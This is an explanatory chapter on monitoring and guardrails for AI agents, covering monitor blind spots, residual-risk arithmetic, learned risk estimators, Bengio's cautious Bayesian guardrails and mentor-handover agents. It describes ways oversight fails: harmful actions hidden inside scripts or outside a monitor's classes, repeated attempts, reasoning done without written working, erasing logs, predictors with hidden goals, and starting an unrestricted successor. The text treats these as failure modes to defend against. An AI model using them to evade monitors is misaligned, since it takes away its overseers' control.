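Some harmful events never reach the monitor. A monitor that checks tool calls will record that the agent ran a script called cleanup.sh, but not the deletions the script makes. It may also misclassify the events it does receive. The monitor in the replay study classified tools by words in their names, such as "delete" or "send", and exactly matched human labels for 47 of 54 tool names.

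Terms such as "sensitive" are harder still, because whether a message leaks private information depends on what it says. Kekatos and colleagues also replayed R-Judge, a collection in which most unsafe cases are harmful because of their content. Their rules flagged only 23.6% of the unsafe records, along with 16.3% of the safe ones. Such cases need a person or a language model to judge them, and either can make mistakes.

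A monitor also cannot enforce a rule that nobody wrote. Almost all of the 136 STAC attacks that it missed at the final step ended with an action outside the monitor's five classes, such as changing a spam filter or a calendar entry.

Steps that are each permitted can also cause harm in combination, as when an agent moves production data to a temporary volume and then clears that volume. A monitor could catch this if it treated any volume that receives production data as production storage. The rules of Xiao and colleagues can also count calls and add up quantities, so a company could limit the total number of records an agent changes. But someone has to anticipate each dangerous combination.

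Some monitors also read the reasoning that a model writes before it acts, but UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) warns that this is becoming less reliable. 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026) gives the example of GPT-6 Astra solving, without written working, mathematics problems that take a strong student about 40 minutes. For earlier models, the figure was 6 minutes.

### Residual risk

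The *residual risk* is the probability that a violation happens despite the monitor. If $p$ is the violation probability without the monitor and $m$ is the chance that the monitor misses a violation when there is one, then

$$\text{residual risk} = p \times m.$$

Suppose the coding agent tries to delete production data without approval in 1 of every 1,000 runs. The company tests its monitor on ordinary delete commands and finds that it blocks 99% of them, so $m$ appears to be 0.01 and the residual risk 10 in a million runs. But 5% of the attempts use a cloud command that also destroys the backups, and the monitor blocks only half of those. The table shows what happens in a million runs.

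| Kind of attempt | Attempts | Share blocked | Expected to get through at 99% | Actually get through |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary delete command | 950 | 99% | 9.5 | 9.5 |
| Command that also destroys the backups | 50 | 50% | 0.5 | 25 |
| All attempts | 1,000 | 96.6% | 10 | 34.5 |

The total risk is about 3.5 times the company's estimate, and the risk of losing data permanently is 50 times as high. Someone who saw only the average detection rate of 96.6% would not notice the problem. A random sample of 100 attempts would include only about five serious ones, too few to measure a 50% detection rate accurately.

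Detection rates vary at least this much in practice. In the replay study, the monitor detected 70.1% of successful attacks on AgentDojo overall, but 97.4% in banking tasks and only 16.5% in travel tasks. A travel company relying on the overall rate would expect the monitor to miss about 30% of successful attacks, but it missed 83.5% of those in the travel recordings.

An evaluator should therefore estimate $m$ separately for each serious kind of violation. By the 3/n rule, showing that the monitor misses fewer than 1% of one kind requires it to catch all of about 300 examples. Those examples must also resemble real violations. For its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, UK AISI tested a monitor on examples of cheating that people had found by hand, and it treats the monitor's counts as lower bounds because the monitor may have missed other cases. Examples that people can find are probably easier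 than average for a monitor to catch, so testing on them may underestimate $m$.

Finally, $m$ has to cover the whole run, because a blocked agent may try again. If the agent tries three different ways to delete the data, and each has an independent 50% chance of getting past the monitor, the chance that at least one succeeds is 87.5%. An evaluator who used the 50% miss rate for a single attempt would estimate the residual risk at about 57% of its true value.

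## Can the risk of the next action be estimated while the agent runs?

Researchers have built monitors that estimate the risk of the next action for simulated cars and household robots, but the evidence covers only narrow tasks where violations are common. Others have proved limits on the risk for idealised agents that nobody can build yet.

A live estimate is attractive because it doesn't require a forecast of everything the agent will meet. To calculate the violation probability of the coding agent, the company had to know how often credentials fail. Once they have failed in a particular run, that frequency no longer matters, and the relevant quantity is the risk given everything that has happened so far:

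$$r(h) = \Pr(V(\tau) = 1 \mid h),$$

where $h$ is the history of the run. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, in *Bounding the probability of harm from an AI to create a guardrail*, calls ordinary safety tests "spot checks" and proposes judging each case as it arises, rejecting any answer or action that is too risky. Unlike a rule that blocks a forbidden action, an estimate of $r(h)$ can also raise an alarm several steps earlier, while there is still time to help the agent.

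### Learning the risk from recorded runs

Wang, Poskitt and colleagues (2025), in *ProbGuard*, estimate the risk from records of earlier runs. Their monitor, which they first released in August 2025 as Pro2Guard, works as follows:

1. An expert chooses yes-or-no facts that matter for the rule, such as whether the stove is on and whether the agent is in the kitchen. Each combination of answers is one state.
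2. A program counts how often the recorded runs moved from each state to each other state, and converts the counts into probabilities.
3. A model checker calculates the chance of ever reaching an unsafe state from each starting state, as in the earlier example of a wrapper that clears storage volumes.
4. During a run, the monitor looks up the agent's current state. If the probability of staying safe is below a threshold $\theta$, it stops the agent or adds a warning to its prompt.

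Suppose the company's records give the following probabilities for the coding agent. The last column shows the chance that the agent eventually deletes production data without approval.

| Current state | Next state | Risk |
|---|---|---|
| Working normally | Working 90%, locked out 1%, finished 9% | 1.1% |
| Locked out by a credential failure | Working 70%, searching for other credentials 20%, finished 10% | 10.9% |
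| Searching for other credentials | Working 50%, violation 50% | 50.5% |

The risks come from three equations. If $w$, $l$ and $s$ are the risks in the three states, then

$$w = 0.9w + 0.01l, \qquad l = 0.7w + 0.2s, \qquad s = 0.5w + 0.5.$$

With $\theta = 0.9$, the monitor raises an alarm when the risk exceeds 10%, which happens as soon as the agent is locked out. With $\theta = 0.7$, it raises an alarm only when the agent starts searching for other credentials. With $\theta = 0.3$, it never raises an alarm before the violation, because the risk never exceeds 70%.

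### Early warnings and false alarms

The first test of the monitor used Apollo, a self-driving system that runs on neural networks and handwritten code instead of a language model. Seven simulated scenarios ended in a collision or a broken traffic law. The monitor warned before the violation in all seven, but some warnings came too late to be useful, and the stricter thresholds also flagged safe driving.

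| Threshold $\theta$ | Alarm when the risk exceeds | Shortest and longest average warning | Safe runs flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 70% | 0.01 and 15.84 seconds | 0% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 0.01 and 23.02 seconds | 75% |
| 0.7 | 30% | 0.77 and 38.66 seconds | 100% |

The longest warning, 38.66 seconds, therefore comes from a setting that also flagged every safe run. At the setting with no false alarms, three of the seven warnings came less than a second before the violation. The shortest came 0.01 seconds before, less than the roughly 0.1 seconds the monitor needs for each check.

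In the second test, Wang, Poskitt and colleagues ran a household agent on GPT-4o-mini and compared stopping it with warning it and letting it continue.

| Response to an alarm | Threshold $\theta$ | Unsafe runs | Completed tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| No monitor | – | 40.6% | 59.4% |
| Stop | 0.3 | 29.2% | 49.0% |
| Stop | 0.5 | 21.4% | 41.1% |
| Stop | 0.7 | 5.2% | 20.3% |
| Stop | 0.9 | 2.6% | 10.4% |
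| Warn | 0.9 | 14.1% | 47.7% |

Stopping the agent at the strictest threshold prevented most unsafe runs, but also most useful work. There were 25 unsafe runs for every 100 completed tasks, compared with 68 without the monitor. When the monitor warned the agent instead, the ratio was almost as good, at 29 per 100, and the agent completed more than four times as many tasks. A warning may be a good choice if mistakes are easy to undo. But the warned agent was still unsafe in 14% of runs, which is unacceptable for irreversible deletions.

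### What if the records don't contain the current state?

The published algorithm builds its model only from states that appear in the recorded runs and has no rule for other states. If an operator treated every unknown state as dangerous, a general-purpose agent would stop whenever it received an unfamiliar task.

A similar problem arises when the state is familiar but nobody has seen the agent go from there to a violation. For the household agent, the researchers add one imaginary observation to every logically possible transition, so that none has a probability of zero. Suppose the company has recorded 300 steps of the coding agent working normally, and none led directly to a deletion. With four possible next states, the adjusted probability of a deletion is 1/304 per step, or about 3% before the agent finishes or gets locked out. That 3% comes entirely from the imaginary observation.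 The driving model omits the adjustment, so it gives such a transition a probability of zero. The company can't tell from either figure whether the true risk is 1 in 100 or 1 in a million.

Wang, Poskitt and colleagues learned each model from only 30 runs. They calculate that guaranteeing an estimate to within 10 percentage points, with 95% confidence, would take 185 to 1,016 runs for driving, and that a stronger guarantee for the household tasks would take 530 to about 100,000. With a 10-point margin, the true risk could still be 10% when the estimate is zero.

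The monitor can also classify a new situation as familiar because the chosen facts leave out what is new about it. If the company's cloud provider introduces a command that deletes backups along with the database, the monitor may still classify the agent as working normally. The method also assumes that only the current state matters, so an agent that has been locked out nine times gets the same estimate as one locked out for the first time. Yet the experiments with resumed tasks showed that long histories can make agents much more likely to break a rule.

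### Acting on a cautious theory

When past records don't cover an action, an estimate of its risk has to rely on assumptions about how the world works. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, propose considering many theories of the world and estimating the risk with a pessimistic one that is still plausible. They compare this to a committee in which one member is right, but nobody knows which. If the committee avoids every action that any member considers too dangerous, it also avoids those that the right member considers too dangerous.

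Each theory $\tau$ gives probabilities for what the agent will observe and for whether an action will cause harm. It starts with a *prior* probability, its plausibility before any data. Bayes' rule then gives its *posterior* probability, which is proportional to the prior multiplied by how well the theory predicted the data $D$. To avoid blocking actions because of absurd theories, the method ranks the theories from most to least plausible and keeps the $n$th one only if

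$$P(\tau_n \mid D) \ge \alpha \sum_{m \le n} P(\tau_m \mid D).$$

The risk estimate is the highest probability of harm under any of the retained theories. Suppose the coding agent is about to clear a storage volume, and three theories were equally plausible at the start.

| Theory | Posterior | Chance of losing production data |
|---|---|---|
| The volume is temporary and the backups are separate | 90% | 0.1% |
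| The same call may also delete data elsewhere | 9% | 50% |
| The volume holds the production database | 1% | 100% |

With $\alpha = 0.015$, the method keeps the first two theories and estimates the risk at 50%. Averaging all three theories gives 5.6%. An operator who blocks actions with a risk above 10% would block this one under the cautious method but allow it under the average.

Bengio and colleagues prove that if $\alpha$ is less than $\delta$ times the prior probability of the true theory, then with probability at least $1-\delta$ the estimate is at least as high as the true risk at every step. The proof resembles the argument about the gambler in the section on barrier certificates. The reciprocal of the true theory's posterior probability never rises on average, so the chance that the posterior ever falls below $\delta$ times its starting value is at most $\delta$. As long as the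 posterior doesn't fall that low, the method keeps the true theory. In the example, the prior is 1/3, so any $\alpha$ below 0.0167 gives 95% confidence.

The paper also has a simpler result for independent data from an unchanging distribution. After enough observations, it is safe to use the single theory with the highest product of posterior probability and predicted harm. But the theorem doesn't specify how many observations are enough, and an agent's observations depend on its earlier actions.

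### How much depends on the prior

Both results require the true theory to be on the list with a prior above zero. As with the world models discussed earlier, the estimate can be too low if every theory leaves out the same danger. A longer list makes this less likely but weakens the estimate. With a million equally plausible theories, 95% confidence requires $\alpha$ below 1 in 20 million. The method must then keep some very implausible theories, and one of them will probably predict harm from almost any action. The operator also has to choose $\alpha$ without knowing which theory is true or its prior probability.

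Bengio and colleagues tested the method on a simple game with 1,024 theories, few enough to calculate everything exactly. In each round, an agent chose one of ten actions and received a reward, but the game "exploded" if the reward was too high. A small $\alpha$ blocked almost every action, so the agent caused few explosions but earned little reward. With a large $\alpha$, the method allowed frequent explosions and usually underestimated the risk of dangerous actions. At intermediate values, it did about as well as averaging over all the theories.

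In this game, 95% confidence requires $\alpha$ to be below about 1 in 20,000, so the settings that let the agent do much gave no useful guarantee. Even a perfect estimate of each action's risk would not have been enough, because a 10% risk per action compounds to 93% over 25 actions.

The data must also record harm correctly. If the coding agent can erase the log of its deletions, the theories "harm occurred" and "harm was logged" fit the data equally well until it first erases the log. Bengio and colleagues point out that both theories remain in consideration if $\alpha$ is small enough. If the correct theory counts tampering with the log as harm, the guardrail could block even the first attempt.

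### Errors that an agent could exploit

The 2024 paper lists several obstacles to a practical guardrail. Nobody knows how to calculate the posterior efficiently for a realistic set of theories or how to find the most cautious plausible theory in time. A complete theory of the agent's surroundings would be too large to use, so the method would have to work with partial explanations. It would also need ways to turn a rule in ordinary language into an event with a probability and to avoid blocking too many harmless actions.

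If a neural network estimates the risk instead, it will make mistakes, and an agent may learn to find them. As with any monitor, repeated attempts raise the chance that a harmful plan gets through, and an agent that can predict the network's mistakes needs fewer attempts. The network's average error on ordinary plans is therefore a poor estimate of its error on plans that an agent chose because their estimated risk was low.

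Bengio launched the nonprofit LawZero in June 2025 with $40 million from donors, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* (November 2026). Its planned system, Scientist AI, would predict events without pursuing goals. The Logic's *The small team in Montreal trying to save the world from AI* reports that LawZero's immediate aim is to build a guardrail that companies could attach to existing models.

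Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, give a rule for such a guardrail. If $H$ is a specified harm, the system withholds an answer when

$$\operatorname{logit}\Pr(H \mid \text{release}) - \operatorname{logit}\Pr(H \mid \text{withhold}) \ge \alpha, \qquad \operatorname{logit} p = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}.$$

Here $\alpha$ limits the increase in risk and is not the cutoff for theories. Raising the probability of harm from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 adds 2.3 to the left side, while raising it from 50% to 60% adds only 0.4. The rule is therefore sensitive to large relative increases in small risks.

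The paper's main theorem addresses the danger that the predictor itself has hidden goals and deliberately underestimates harm. Before training, let $R$ be the largest share of dangerous predictors among those with similar training scores. If training makes them at most $C$ times as common within any such group, then

$$\Pr(\text{training produces a dangerous predictor}) \le C R.$$

For example, if $R$ is one in a million and $C$ is 100, the probability is at most 1 in 10,000. Bengio and colleagues argue that both numbers should be small, because causing serious harm would take many coordinated errors and training never rewards the predictor for the consequences of its answers. Their argument is a reason to expect fewer deceptive predictors. But nobody can calculate $R$ or $C$ in practice, so the theorem does not yet give a numerical bound for any real system.

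It also leaves the obstacles from 2024 largely unresolved. The theorem defines danger by what an ideal reasoner would conclude from the training data, not by what actually happens. If the data contain no sign that a cloud command deletes backups, an honest predictor will underestimate the command's risk. The paper does not cover these honest mistakes or inputs that an attacker designs to fool the predictor. It also does not settle whether many individually acceptable releases could add up to an unacceptable risk.

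LawZero's announcement, *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), proposes experiments to test the argument's assumptions. In late November 2026, LawZero still described guardrails as something it expects Scientist AI to provide.

### Are live estimates accurate?

An estimator is *calibrated* if events it gives a 1% chance happen 1% of the time, and likewise for every other probability. Wang, Poskitt and colleagues call their collision estimates well calibrated but report no comparison with how often collisions followed.

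A calibrated estimator can still fail to distinguish risky tasks from safe ones. For the original coding agent, an estimator that always gives a risk of 1 in 10,000 is perfectly calibrated, but it gives the same estimate for tasks with credential failures, where the risk is 1 in 100. It also stops being calibrated at the messier company, where such failures are more common. A live estimate doesn't need the deployment distribution as an input, but its average accuracy still depends on that distribution.

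Checking a low risk estimate takes as much data as measuring a low violation rate. If the company observes 3,000 actions with an estimated risk of 1 in 10,000 and none causes a violation, the 3/n rule shows only that such actions cause violations less than about once in 1,000 times. The company also can't observe what a blocked action would have done, so it has to test those actions in a realistic copy of its systems.

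Consistency is easier to check. Potash (2026), in *Latent Coherence*, tested whether seven current models obey the *law of total probability*. If exactly one of the circumstances $B_1, \dots, B_n$ holds, this law requires the probability of an event $A$ to satisfy

$$\Pr(A) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \Pr(A \mid B_i)\,\Pr(B_i).$$

For example, suppose a model estimates a 20% chance that a storage tag is wrong, and a risk of data loss of 50% if the tag is wrong and 5% if it is right. The overall risk should then be $0.2 \times 50\% + 0.8 \times 5\% = 14\%$. If the model estimates 5% when asked for the overall risk directly, its estimates contradict one another. Whether a guardrail blocks the action may then depend on how the operator phrased the question.

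Potash asked for each probability in a separate conversation, using evidence such as inspection logs and the past accuracy of news sources. GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 were the most consistent, with average differences of 1.5 and 1.9 percentage points. Claude Haiku 5.5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4-Pro had larger contradictions that persisted when Potash reworded the questions, so averaging repeated answers would not remove them.

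Depending on the model, direct answers with large contradictions were on average 2.2 to 4.8 times as far from the truth as those with small ones. An operator could therefore use a contradiction as a reason to hold an action for review, even without knowing the true risk. But consistent answers can still be wrong. GPT-6.1 Sol's average error was about four times its average contradiction.

The test also used only questions whose true answers lay between 10% and 90%. A difference of 1.5 percentage points hardly matters for a risk of 50%, but it is 150 times as large as a risk of 1 in 10,000. These results therefore give little evidence about the small risks that matter most for a coding agent with production access.

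### Handing over control in new situations

An agent could also stop acting alone simply because a situation is new to it. *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) describes an agent that learns from rewards and hands control to a trusted mentor, either a person or another AI system, when it expects to do badly.

The agent's real rewards always lie between 0 and 1, but its prior includes the possibility of a very large loss, $-L$. After a long period of good rewards, the agent considers such a loss unlikely in familiar situations. In a new situation, its experience no longer rules out a permanent loss, so the value it expects falls. If $q$ is its estimated probability of a permanent loss from now on, its expected value $V$ satisfies

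$$V \le (1-q) \times 1 + q \times (-L) = 1 - (L+1)q.$$

The agent hands over control when $V$ is at most −1, which must happen once $q$ reaches $2/(L+1)$. With $L = 1{,}999$, a 0.1% chance of a permanent loss is enough to make the agent hand over control. The agent also follows a mentor at random times to learn from it, but less and less often. Ebtekar and Cohen prove that the agent eventually does about as well as its best mentor, or better, at almost every step.

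The safety guarantee concerns any event $E$ that a program can recognise from the record of the run, including the agent's latest action. Let $K(E)$ be the length in bits of the shortest such program. If

$$L \ge 2^{K(E)+C}$$

for some fixed constant $C$, the agent never causes $E$ on its own before a mentor has caused it. For the coding agent, $E$ could be an unapproved deletion of production data, provided that the record shows which data are in production and whether anyone approved the deletion. The guarantee doesn't require anyone to tell the agent about $E$ in advance, so it also covers simple kinds of disaster that nobody has thought of.

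Each extra bit in the program doubles the $L$ required for this protection. If recognising an unapproved deletion takes a program of 100 bytes, $L$ must exceed $10^{240}$. The proven limit on the number of safety handovers grows in proportion to $L$, so with an $L$ this large the limit is too high to be useful.

The agent also cannot be built as described, because its prior covers every environment a computer could simulate, and no computer can calculate the resulting predictions. Ebtekar and Cohen mention a version that considers only events a program can recognise quickly, but it would still be very slow. They suggest that neural networks might approximate the method, and say experiments are needed to show whether a useful balance between safety and performance exists.

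A practical version would still need safe mentors. If the mentor deletes production data by mistake, the guarantee no longer rules out the agent doing the same later. The agent also can't distinguish good surprises from bad ones, so it may hand over control just before achieving something no mentor could. Finally, it might create a successor without the same restrictions. A coding agent with a cloud account could start one on another server, and the mentor who took over from the original agent might be unable to stop the successor.
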